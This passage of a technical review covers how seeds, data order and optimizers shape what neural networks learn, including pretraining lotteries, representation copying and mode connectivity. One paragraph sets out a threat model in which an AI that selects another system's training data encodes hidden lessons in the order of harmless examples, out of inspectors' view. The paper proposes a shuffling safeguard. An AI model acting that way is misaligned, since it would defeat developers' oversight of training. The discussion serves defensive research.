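Both of these experiments start from a pretrained model, whereas Yang and Park (2026) varied pretraining itself in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They used a small artificial world, which let them pretrain 278 models from different seeds and compare what each had learned with the truth about that world.

The world contains 5,175 cities with known coordinates. The training text consists of statements about seven geometric relations between cities, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two of them. The text never gives the coordinates, so a model has to learn something like a map to predict it well. The models were six-layer transformers.

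Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task. Given four cities, the model has to find the angle between the line from the first city to the second and the line from the third to the fourth, to within 10 degrees. In the fine-tuning data, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Each test question mixed cities from the two groups. Random guessing gets 6% of these questions right, and always giving the most common angle gets 10%. Yang and Park count a model as generalizing only if it scores above 20.5%.

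The final pretraining losses of all 278 models lay within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 62 models passed the 20.5% threshold. Most of the others had learned the fine-tuning task well, since the median accuracy on new questions of the familiar kind was 89%. (Yang and Park report the highest accuracy each model reached at any point in fine-tuning, so a model stopped at a fixed time might do worse.)

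Pretraining loss did not predict well which models would generalize. Fifteen models scored at least 30% on mixed questions, and two of them were among the 27 models with the lowest loss, about as many as expected by chance. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from earlier checkpoints that all had the same loss. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%, and it correlated at 0.84 with the same model's accuracy after full pretraining. For many models, the outcome was therefore largely settled before pretraining ended, which is relevant to Hebbar and Hubinger's question of whether one can predict how a model will turn out by inspecting it partway through training.

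The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each and found that the pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance. They had picked those seven to cover the range of outcomes, which inflates the figure. With 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning runs each, the pretraining seed explained 73.6%. The fine-tuning seed mattered most for models near the threshold. One of these scored from 9% to 31% across runs, while neither of the two worst models exceeded 10%.

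### Crossing ten initializations with ten data orders

A pretraining seed in this experiment sets both the initial weights and the data order. To separate their effects, Yang and Park took ten seeds, paired each seed's initialization with the data order of each of the other nine, and ran full pretraining for all 90 new combinations.

Neither initialization nor data order alone predicted a seed's score. A seed's original score had a correlation of −0.12 with the average score of its initialization under other data orders, and 0.02 with the average score of its data order under other initializations. The best original run's initialization averaged only 15% with other data orders, and that run's data order averaged 18% with other initializations. The best new combination scored 36%, although the two runs it came from had scored 30% and 25%.

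Combining parts of good runs also did no better than starting afresh. Fourteen of the 90 new combinations (16%) passed the 20.5% threshold, compared with 22% of the original 278 models. A developer who found a lucky run could not expect similar results from reusing its initialization with new data in a new order.

Yang and Park interpret the grid as evidence of an interaction between initialization and data order. This is the most likely interpretation, but each combination has only one pretraining run, so the experiment can't separate a true interaction from noise that neither seed controls. Also, with only ten seeds, a measured correlation of −0.12 is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.55. The experiment rules out an initialization that performs best with nearly every data order, but not a moderate advantage for some initializations.

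### What the lucky models had learned

Yang and Park suspected that the models differed in their internal representations of the cities, the patterns of activity that each city's name produces in the network. They first tested whether a good representation would be enough. In a separate version of the setup, they fed each city's true coordinates into the network throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, and accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 17%, so the gain came from the correct coordinates and not just from having a label for each city.

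They then tried to copy a representation from one model to another. They continued pretraining a poor model, the recipient, with an extra loss that pulled its internal activity towards that of a good model, the teacher:

L = ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

Here h₅ is the model's activity after the fifth of its six layers on the text x. They kept applying this loss during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same recipients to match the teacher's output probabilities on the pretraining text instead.

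| Recipient | Ordinary fine-tuning | After copying outputs | After copying the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First poor model | 9.6% | 7.3% | 28.0% |
| Second poor model | 7.5% | 7.3% | 27.1% |

Copying outputs brought the recipients' predictions closer to the teacher's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, fell by more than half for both recipients, but neither generalized any better after fine-tuning. Two models can therefore make very similar predictions on the pretraining text and still turn out differently after later training, and testing the pretrained models' outputs might not reveal this difference.

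The copied representation did not last when Yang and Park removed the extra loss before fine-tuning. One recipient rose to 20% and fell back to 13%, and the other reached only 10%. The successful recipients had the teacher's influence throughout fine-tuning, which is a weaker result than a one-time transplant would have been. Still, a single teacher raised seven of eight recipients from 7–15% to 27–35%.

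The experiments also suggest why accuracy on familiar questions poorly predicts generalization. A model with a poor map can still learn the fine-tuning task by distorting its representation. When Yang and Park added a penalty that slowed changes to the representation, models with poor maps could no longer fit the task, and accuracy on familiar questions then ranged from 10% to 86%. With the penalty, this accuracy alone was enough to identify most of the models that would generalize.

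### The same test in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They used the versions with 160 million and 410 million weights, each of which has ten copies pretrained from different seeds. The fine-tuning text described invented people, cities and countries. It gave each person's city and each city's country, but included questions about which country a person lived in for only 240 of the 400 people. The test consisted of these questions for the other 160, so the model had to combine two facts it had learned separately.

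After ordinary fine-tuning, the ten smaller models answered between 21% and 32% of the test questions correctly, and the ten larger ones between 30% and 54%. Each figure comes from one fine-tuning run, so the fine-tuning seed may account for part of the variation within each group.

Copying a representation helped here too, raising the worst small model's accuracy from 22% to 40%. A control that held the model close to its own original representation reached only 26% at the same layer. Among the larger models, Yang and Park copied from two teachers into two weak recipients. Copying the representation at either of two deep layers raised one recipient's accuracy from 28% to between 47% and 56%, and the other's from 37% to between 48% and 55%. In 22 of these 24 settings, every run with a teacher beat every control run. Matching the teacher's outputs again left test accuracy close to that of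 ordinary fine-tuning.

Yang and Park found these results after some searching. Their first attempt with the larger models, which used earlier layers and a stronger pull towards the teacher, did no better than the control. One of the two teachers had scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, but they chose it because it did well when a penalty limited changes to its representation. So the teacher does not simply transfer its ordinary test score.

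Yang and Park also note that most of their causal evidence comes from the artificial world, and that nobody knows whether the lottery exists in much larger pretraining runs. Copying a learned representation reached only about 28% in that world, compared with 90% using the true coordinates. They also could not identify what makes a representation good, and simple measures of the internal map barely predicted which models would generalize.

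### Whether later training removes earlier differences

Identical further training might erase differences between seeds, so those differences don't establish history dependence. To test for history dependence, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend pairing runs by seed, changing one source of memory at a time, and stating whether the optimizer's running averages carried over between phases. They would measure the effect in the models' predictions, because changes in internal representation alone don't show what caused those changes.

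Yang and Park pretrained some models on text from an artificial world that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. These models formed two separate maps. Further training on text that did relate the two groups did not join the maps, and none of 25 fine-tuning runs passed the threshold. But those runs came from only five pretrained models. Since 78% of ordinary models also fail, five ordinary models would all fail about 28% of the time. The result fits the idea that early separation is hard to undo, but it is weaker evidence than 25 independent failures would be.

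*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) describes a more direct test with small convolutional networks and handwritten digits. Two networks started from the same weights. One learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned 5–9 first. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, in the same order, for 10,000 updates (about 26 epochs). Mutlu reset the optimizer's running averages before this last phase, so earlier training could affect it only through the weights.

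Mutlu compared the networks' internals with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks arrange the same images in a similar way relative to each other. A CKA of 1 means the same arrangement, apart from rotation and scale. The history score averages this over two layers:

H = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂) / 2

In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other, both at 97% or more. At that point, their average history score was 0.139, and they gave different answers on 3.1% of test images. Extending the last phase to 50,000 updates in five pairs didn't eliminate these differences. The score was then 0.190, and the networks disagreed on 2.9% of images.

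So the networks differed in behavior as well as representation, though only slightly. Two networks with accuracies around 98.5% can't disagree on much more than 3% of images, even if they never make the same mistake. The result was similar in five pairs that learned upright digits and digits rotated by 90° in opposite orders before training on a mixture of both. Their history score averaged 0.162, and they disagreed on 3.2% of images. But Mutlu tested the networks only on kinds of images they had trained on, so neither experiment shows whether the two histories led to different behavior out of distribution.

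The bigger problem is the lack of a suitable baseline. Small differences grow during training, as the experiments with GPU noise showed, so two networks that learned the digits in the same sequence but from slightly different batches might end up just as far apart. In that case, the history score would show that the early difference had lasting effects, but the final networks would retain no trace of which digits came first.

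Another of Mutlu's measurements hints that a specific effect of the training order survived. He trained new linear classifiers on the frozen internal activity of both networks. With 50 labeled examples per digit, the classifiers scored 0.58 percentage points higher on average for networks that had learned 0–4 first (p = 0.027). Random divergence would favor neither order. But the gap shrank to 0.09 points with 500 examples per digit, and it was statistically significant for only one of the four amounts of data he tried.

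The size of the effect also depends on the training setup. In another five pairs, Mutlu replaced the usual activation function, which outputs zero for all negative inputs, with one that has a small slope for them. The final history score fell from 0.155 to 0.115 and disagreement from 2.6% to 1.4%, although with five pairs the drop in the score was not statistically significant. All of Mutlu's runs used SGD without weight decay. Das and colleagues found that weight decay helps erase the effects of initial scale, so it might also erase some of this history.

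Networks with different internals can also have learned the same rule. *Same features, different encodings* (Manning-Coe, 2025) compared networks that generalized only after a long delay with networks that improved steadily, on three tasks including handwritten digits and modular addition. Both kinds of network learned the same features, but they differed by up to a factor of ten in how efficiently they encoded them. A measure such as CKA could show a difference between two such networks even if they solve the task in essentially the same way.

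### Preference training by two routes

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) tested history dependence in Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. A setting called β controls how training balances these preferences against staying close to the original model.

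One group of models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. The other trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then for 200 steps at 0.01. Pollanen scored the models by how much more probable they made correct answers than incorrect ones, so that a positive score means the model favors the correct answer. These are the averages over five seeds:

| Type of question | Number of questions | β = 0.01 throughout | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p |
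|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3 | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Required format | 4 | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | 2 | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen concludes that a period at higher β causes a loss that lower β doesn't repair. But the models that went through this period also trained for twice as many steps, which could have caused the loss by itself. The comparison doesn't include a control trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01.

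The scores also vary a lot between seeds. In Pollanen's main experiment, a single run at β = 0.01 scored +1.25 on resisting false claims, while the five runs at the same setting in the table averaged −0.75. That difference is twice the difference between the two routes. Unlike Mutlu's history score, these scores measure behavior, but nine questions and five seeds are limited evidence of lasting damage.

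### Information carried by the order of the data

The strongest effect of order on behavior comes from *The Order Is The Message*, which the first section gave as an example of recipe sensitivity. The task was addition modulo 9,973, in which the sum starts again from zero when it reaches 9,973. The training set contained 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs of numbers, or 0.3%. These are the results of the main runs, which all used the same examples and started from the same weights:

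| Order of the examples | Accuracy on new pairs | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the remainder of the first number after division by 99 | 99.5% | 487 |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% | 5,000 |

Within 700 epochs, the network generalized for five of six seeds with the sorted remainders and for all six with the repeated random order. The two unsuccessful orders, one of which was the new shuffle every epoch that most developers use, were each tested with only one seed. The network with reshuffled data might also have generalized eventually, since long delays are common on this task.

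A short calculation shows how order enters training. Suppose the network takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B, with step size η. The first step changes the weights, so the gradient for B is no longer what it was at the starting point θ:

∇L_B(θ − η∇L_A) ≈ ∇L_B − η H_B ∇L_A

Here H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on B, which describes how its gradient changes as the weights move. Taking B first gives a correction of −η H_A ∇L_B instead. The final weights after the two sequences therefore differ by about

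η² (H_B ∇L_A − H_A ∇L_B)

For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, and batch A pulls it towards 1 with gradient w − 1 while batch B pulls it towards 0 with gradient w. Starting at w = 0 with learning rate η = 0.1, training on A then B ends at 0.09, while B then A ends at 0.1. Such differences tend to cancel if the software reshuffles the data every epoch, because their direction keeps changing, but they can add up if the same order repeats.

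The order left a specific trace inside the networks. Networks often solve modular addition by representing numbers as waves of different frequencies. With the sorted remainders, the dominant frequency early in training was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99 and rounded. It appeared in all six runs, although each had different initial weights and a different selection of training pairs. No single example contains the number 99, so the networks must have learned it from the sequence. With the repeated random order, the main run began with frequency 2,205 instead. *The Order Is The Message* treats this as evidence that order carries information separately from the examples.

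This is hard to reconcile with a prior conditioned only on the data, at least for training of limited length. But the effect was much smaller when data were plentiful. When the training set contained about a quarter of all pairs for addition modulo 97, networks eventually generalized under every order compared, so order mainly affected how long they took to learn. Averaged over five seeds, repeating one random order instead of reshuffling shortened training from 253 to 230 epochs with strong weight decay, and from 1,776 to 1,206 with weak weight decay.

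Modular addition may also be unusually sensitive to order. Any fixed sequence of the numbers contains a mixture of frequencies that happen to be useful for solving the task, while a fixed order of ordinary text might contain nothing comparably useful. *The Order Is The Message* nevertheless raises a safety concern about AI systems that choose training data for other systems. If developers reward the first system for the second one's performance, the first could come to arrange harmless examples in a sequence that teaches something the examples themselves don't contain, and inspecting the examples would not reveal it. The experiments don't include such a pair of systems. As a safeguard, the paper proposes having a separate process shuffle the data before training.

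## Mode connectivity and what it shows about separate runs

McCoy and colleagues suggested that their copies of BERT ended in different local minima. One can test this by measuring the loss at weight settings between those of two finished runs. The loss surface gives the loss for every setting of the weights, and training ends at a low point on it, called a mode. Mode connectivity is the study of whether paths of low loss join the modes that separate runs reach.

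### The loss barrier

The simplest path is a straight line. Every point on the line between two networks with weights θ_A and θ_B is itself a network, with weights λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B for some λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, each of its weights is the average of the two corresponding weights. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the weighted average of the two networks' own losses:

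B(θ_A, θ_B) = max_λ [ L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B) ]

Suppose two networks have losses of 0.2 and 0.4, and a network whose weights are halfway between theirs has a loss of 1.5. That is 1.2 above the average of their losses, 0.3, so the barrier between them is at least 1.2. If the barrier between two networks is close to zero, they have linear mode connectivity. A basin is a region of weight space where every pair of models has linear mode connectivity.

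### A barrier between two copies of one function

A barrier can appear even between networks that compute exactly the same function. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = relu(w₁x) + relu(w₂x)

A network with two hidden units and weights (a, b) computes relu(ax) + relu(bx), where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With weights (1, −1), the output is relu(x) + relu(−x), which is |x|. Weights (−1, 1) swap the two units, so the output is still |x|. Halfway between these settings, the weights are (0, 0) and the output is always 0. If the task is to output |x| and the loss is the average squared error at x = 1 and x = −1, both networks have a loss of 0 and the midpoint has a loss of 1. The loss barrier between them is therefore 1. Relabeling the second network's hidden units removes the barrier, because its weights are then also (1, −1).

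Real networks have far more such copies. A single layer of 512 units can be ordered in 512! ways, or about 10^1166, without changing what the network computes. Nothing makes two runs that start from different random weights end up with the same order, so a barrier between them is weak evidence that they learned different things.

### Curved paths

In the two-unit example, no path at all keeps the loss at zero. One weight has to be positive and the other negative, and neither can change sign without passing through 0, where the network gets one of the two inputs wrong. But suppose both networks have a third unit, with a weight of 0. There is then a route with two bends:

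(1, −1, 0) → (0, −1, 1) → (−1, 0, 1) → (−1, 1, 0)

On the first leg, the third unit gradually replaces the first. Halfway along, the two contribute relu(0.5x) + relu(0.5x), which equals relu(x). The first unit then replaces the second in the same way, and the second replaces the third. The network computes |x| at every point on this route, although the straight line still has a barrier of 1.

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found low-loss paths between image classifiers that had started from different random weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) point out in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that the loss stays almost constant along these paths, but that straight lines between the same networks cross barriers of higher loss. The minima that different runs reach are therefore not isolated from each other, even though the paths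 between them are not straight.

Curved paths are poor evidence that two networks are alike, however, because researchers have to search for them. One common kind is

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B

where t runs from 0 to 1 and an optimizer adjusts θ_M until the loss is low along the whole curve. θ_M has as many adjustable numbers as the network itself. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, derive from earlier theorems that if a network has enough spare weights, a continuous low-loss path joins any two of its solutions, even ones that rely on completely different features of the input. Straight lines are a more demanding test.

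### When a run settles into a basin

Frankle and colleagues tested how long the order of the data affects where a run ends. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random crops and flips. They then measured the classification error at 30 points on the straight line between the two copies' final weights, and treated a rise of less than 2% as no barrier.

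When the copies split at the start, only LeNet had no barrier. For all the larger networks, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, although both copies had started from identical weights. But the barrier disappeared if the copies shared a short first part of training:

| Network | Images | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | None |
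| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These figures are for error on test images. On training images, the two ImageNet networks needed more training before the split, and Inception-v3 still had a barrier at the latest split Frankle and colleagues tried.

Copies that split late also have less time to move apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues checked this with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training the copies for a full-length run after the split, regardless of when they split. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

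For these networks, then, only the data order early in training affects which basin a network ends up in. The later order may still affect the network's behavior, since two networks in one basin can compute different functions, and Frankle and colleagues measured error only on ordinary images.

Their copies saw different data for the rest of training, so the experiment doesn't show how small a difference is enough to separate two runs. To find out, Kwok and colleagues copied a network partway through training, changed one copy slightly, and removed all other noise by training both on the same batches with deterministic software. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to produce a barrier between the finished networks, but the same change later had no such effect. This "butterfly effect" makes it less surprising that GPU rounding alone separated networks almost as much as different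 initial weights did.

Kwok and colleagues also controlled the size of the change, and a large enough one led even a stable network to a different basin. This partly answers Hebbar and Hubinger's question of whether a model that has entered a cluster returns to it after a slight nudge. Late in training, only large nudges move a network out of its basin.

Wider and shallower networks were more stable, as were networks trained with a more gradual learning rate warmup, but none of these changes removed the instability near initialization. Pretrained networks were more stable by orders of magnitude, but the effect varied a lot between tasks, and for some language models more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable.

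Training resembles chaotic systems such as the weather only in part. In a simple chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, but Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in either the distance between the two networks' weights or the barrier. The distance and the barrier were strongly correlated in some settings but not in general, so one can't use distance in place of the barrier.

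### Reordering the units

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that barriers between runs from different initial weights are all like the one in the |x| example. They proposed that if two networks are wide enough, some reordering of one network's units will very probably remove the barrier between them. On this view, nearly all runs end in the same basin if we ignore the order of their units.

Ainsworth and colleagues tested this by reordering the units of one network to bring its weights as close as possible to those of the other. This removed the barrier for some image classifiers, but only very wide ones. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 had to be 32 times its usual width and VGG-16 four times. The first successes also required a particular way of normalizing the networks' internal values, though later work removed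 this condition.

Ito and colleagues found that the weights of very wide networks can be averaged without first reordering their neurons. When they averaged two separately trained ResNet-20s at 32 times the usual width, accuracy fell by only 2.7 percentage points without reordering, compared with 5.1 points with the reordering method. Even a random reordering left the accuracy high. These results are evidence against most researchers' assumption that width helps because it provides more orderings to choose from.

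The |x| example can illustrate their explanation. Let the network have four hidden units and give each an output weight vᵢ, so that f(x) is the sum of vᵢ relu(wᵢx). Network A uses only the first two units and network B only the last two:

- A has w = (1, −1, 0, 0) and v = (1, 1, 0, 0).
- B has w = (0, 0, 1, −1) and v = (0, 0, 1, 1).

The average has w = (½, −½, ½, −½) and v = (½, ½, ½, ½), so it computes ½ · ½ · (|x| + |x|), or |x|/2. The two networks run side by side without interfering, and the only error is that the output is too small. This change of scale wouldn't affect a classifier's accuracy. Ito and colleagues found that very wide networks behave approximately like this. At the midpoint, the output of layer ℓ is close to (½)^ℓ times the sum of the two networks' outputs at that layer. They had to rescale the final output to bring the loss barrier close to zero as well. With weaker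 weight decay, the networks used more of the available directions in weight space, and the barrier returned.

Two runs with no barrier between them may still have learned different things. Suppose network A classifies stars and moons by location, network B classifies them by shape, and averaging their weights gives a network that adds their outputs. A and B are both right on every training picture, so the averaged network is too, and the line between them has no barrier in training accuracy. Yet they disagree about a star at the top left, which A calls a moon.

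In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) aligned pairs of ResNet-20s at 16 times the usual width by reordering their neurons, then moved each network's weights a tenth of the way toward its partner's. This raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while equally long moves in random directions changed almost nothing. A plausible explanation is that the networks still made different mistakes after alignment, so each could correct some of the other's.

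### Wider symmetries in transformers

Reordering isn't the only way to change a network's weights without changing its function, especially in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sort such changes into four classes:

- Permutations reorder the units.
- Semi-permutations also allow one to split a unit, because relu(z) = relu(αz) + relu((1 − α)z) for any α between 0 and 1.
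- Orthogonal transformations rotate or reflect the signal that passes from layer to layer. If the normalization step depends only on the signal's overall length, one can undo the rotation in the next layer.
- Invertible maps apply where two matrices only ever appear as a product. The strength of attention between two words depends on a product QKᵀ, so one can multiply Q by an invertible matrix U if one multiplies Kᵀ by U⁻¹ to compensate.

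Theus and colleagues trained small transformers from different seeds and let an optimizer find the reorderings and rotations that minimized the loss near the middle of the line. These are the barriers that remained:

| How they aligned the networks | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching units with similar activity | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
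| Matching similar weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, without rotations | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Most of the apparent separation between these runs therefore came from the choice of coordinates. All of it did for the vision transformers, but a loss barrier of 0.41 remained for the language model. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next word fragment, a rise of 0.41 divides that probability by about 1.5 on average. These results also come from models with only six layers.

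Evidence from 2026 suggests that larger tasks are harder. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) studied how a transformer's symmetries depend on how it represents word positions. Many current language models use rotary encodings, which insert a rotation between Q and Kᵀ that depends on the distance between the two words. An arbitrary U no longer cancels, so these models have far fewer equivalent settings.

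Tran and colleagues reset part of a trained transformer to random weights, retrained only that part with different seeds, and aligned the resulting networks. The barrier reliably disappeared when they reset only the first attention layer, but when they reset the whole transformer, it disappeared only on small datasets. It remained on ImageNet and three large text collections, whichever head orderings and seeds they tried. They point out that this doesn't rule out a suitable alignment. Nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep network, and there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best one.

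Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, measured the barrier that remains after alignment for small GPT-2 models on five text datasets. Between two models trained with the same optimizer, the barrier was 0.18 to 0.45 along a straight line and 0.01 to 0.06 along a path with a single bend.

They also proved that two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, can lead to solutions that no low-loss path connects. Their proof uses a larger version of the |x| example, with two hidden units and training inputs in opposite pairs, x and −x. Each unit has to handle one input from every pair. Many pairs can be divided between the units in many ways, and any path from one division to another gets some training example wrong along the way. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, favors solutions in which no single weight is large, while the newer Muon limits how much a whole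 weight matrix can amplify its input. For suitable data, the solutions that satisfy these two constraints divide the inputs differently, and the loss reaches at least ½ somewhere on every path between them.

This is recipe sensitivity, because changing only the optimizer leads to a separate set of solutions. The result comes from a tiny network trained on specially constructed data, though. In the GPT-2 experiments, a bent path of low loss did join AdamW models to Muon models, but the loss on other kinds of text changed more along such paths. Zhang and colleagues trained an AdamW model and a Muon model on one dataset and evaluated the models between them on another. On the second dataset, the loss fell below the weighted average of the two original models' losses, while on familiar text it rose slightly above that average. A path with nearly constant loss on familiar data can therefore pass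 through models that behave differently on other data.

### Two basins in the BERT models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested whether basins correspond to behavior. From McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT, they picked the five that did best and the five that did worst on sentence pairs with the same words but different meanings. The loss on familiar sentences had no barrier along straight lines between copies in the same group, but it usually had one between copies in different groups.

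To sort all 100 copies, they needed a more sensitive measure, because the loss on a line between two copies often falls before it rises. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 1.0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 1.0. The loss barrier is 0, since the loss never exceeds 1.0, but there is clearly a hump in the middle. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the largest loss barrier on any part of the line:

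CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max B(θ′, θ″), over all points θ′ and θ″ on the line from θ_A to θ_B

In this example the gap is 0.7, the height of the hump above the two points with a loss of 0.2. They computed the gap for every pair of copies and let a clustering algorithm divide the copies into two groups. They then did the same for two other tasks, with 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned to recognize duplicate questions and 48 fine-tuned to judge grammar. The clustering used only familiar data. These are the average scores of the resulting groups:

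| Task and measure | Test data | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, accuracy | Familiar | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| | Same words, no entailment | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Duplicate questions, F1 score | Familiar | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| | Questions with rearranged words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammar, correlation with the correct labels | Familiar | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| | Sentences from other sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

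The entailment result is the clearest. The twelve copies in the smaller group mostly ignored word order, and all of them scored well below the larger group's average on sentences with the same words.

The other 88 copies did worse on a different kind of trap, in which the second sentence is a complete phrase from the first. For example, "If the doctor slept, the lawyer left" doesn't entail "The doctor slept." To make this mistake, a model has to recognize phrases, so Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group had learned something about syntax and the smaller group had not. The two basins correspond to two shortcuts, and the larger group's shortcut requires more grammar.

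The other tasks give weaker support. On duplicate questions, the groups differed by seven standard deviations on the familiar test but only 2.4 on the rearranged questions, so the split could reflect overall quality as much as strategy. On the grammar task, the smaller group was a single copy, which did best of all 48 on sentences from other sources. Only the order of the data varied in those runs, so that was enough to put this copy in a different basin.

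Relabeled units probably don't explain these barriers. All copies started from the same pretrained weights, and when Juneja and colleagues ran an alignment algorithm on them, the best match it found left every unit in place. Sharpness, a measure of how fast the loss rises around a model, didn't explain the differences in generalization.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) examined where in the same models the two groups differ. They joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another and tested the combination on familiar sentences. Combinations within a group lost almost no accuracy, whichever layer they were joined at. Combinations across groups also worked well until about three quarters of the layers came from the first copy, beyond which accuracy dropped sharply. The two groups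 therefore seem to share most of their processing and diverge near the end.

#### Whether runs leave their basin

To see whether more training would move a run out of the worse basin, Juneja and colleagues measured the gaps between the duplicate-question models at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models from the worse group that were close to the boundary drifted toward the better group. Models near the center of either group moved closer to that center.

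This is some of the best evidence for the stable clusters that Hebbar and Hubinger described, and it suggests that one could predict a model's final strategy partway through training. But it comes from the task on which the two strategies differed least, and fine-tuning lasted only three epochs. The runs also weren't pushed toward the other basin, so they don't show how much it would take to move a model out of its own.

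The basins also depend on the training recipe. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained longer and slightly differently. Its fine-tuned copies did much better on sentences with the same words and formed no clear groups, although the gaps between them were about as large as those between BERT copies. A gap of a given size therefore doesn't always mean that two models use different strategies. The groups also largely disappeared for BERT when Juneja and colleagues trained the new classifier alone before training the whole network.

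### What a barrier implies

Lubana and colleagues tried to turn the connection between barriers and behavior into a general rule. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance intact. For example, changing the background of each picture while keeping the object raises the loss of a model that relies on the background, but not of one that relies on the object's shape.

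"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" conjectures that if no straight low-loss line joins two models, even after accounting for all the architecture's symmetries, the models must be mechanistically dissimilar. The paper shows this for a one-hidden-layer network on simplified data and otherwise relies on experiments.

These experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs with a small box added at a position that revealed the correct class. Networks trained on these pictures learned to use the box, while networks trained on ordinary photographs ignored it. Curved paths joined the two kinds of network, but straight lines did not, even after reordering the neurons. The barriers show that networks using different rules for the same task can be in separate basins, but they are not an example of spread across runs, because the networks had different training data.

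Lubana and colleagues then fine-tuned networks that relied on the box using 2,500 ordinary photographs. They also tried a method that adds a penalty to force a barrier between the new network and the old one, and a second penalty that makes the network represent pictures with and without boxes alike. These are the accuracies when 60% of the original training pictures had boxes:

| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a forced barrier |
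|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, photograph replaced | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The two networks perform equally well on pictures without boxes. But the first network's predictions still follow the box wherever it appears, while the second network ignores it. Ordinary fine-tuning did not remove the old rule because the rule never caused an error on pictures without boxes, so the finished model's behavior still depends on its training history.

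The learning rate also mattered. In a related experiment with 100 epochs of fine-tuning, a small or medium rate usually left the network in its original basin, still using the box. A large rate produced a barrier, and the network stopped using the box. The method that forces a barrier worked less well on CIFAR-100, where the networks still did much better with the box than without it.

The conjecture is hard to apply to separate pretraining runs because it requires accounting for the symmetries between models. The barrier that Theus and colleagues couldn't remove from GPT-2 may come from a real difference between the models or from an imperfect alignment. Barriers between fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model are easier to interpret because the copies' units start out aligned.

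### What a missing barrier leaves open

Even in very simple models, the lack of a loss barrier between two solutions doesn't show that they use the same features. Lubana and colleagues point out that in a linear problem, any two solutions are joined by a straight line of solutions, whatever features they use. Suppose a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁, x₂ and y are all equal in the training data. The weights (1, 0) use only the first feature and the weights (0, 1) use only the second. Every point on the line between them, such as (½, ½), fits the data perfectly, as do the two endpoints, so there is no barrier. But if x₂ becomes random after training, the first model still predicts y correctly, while the second model's predictions become random.

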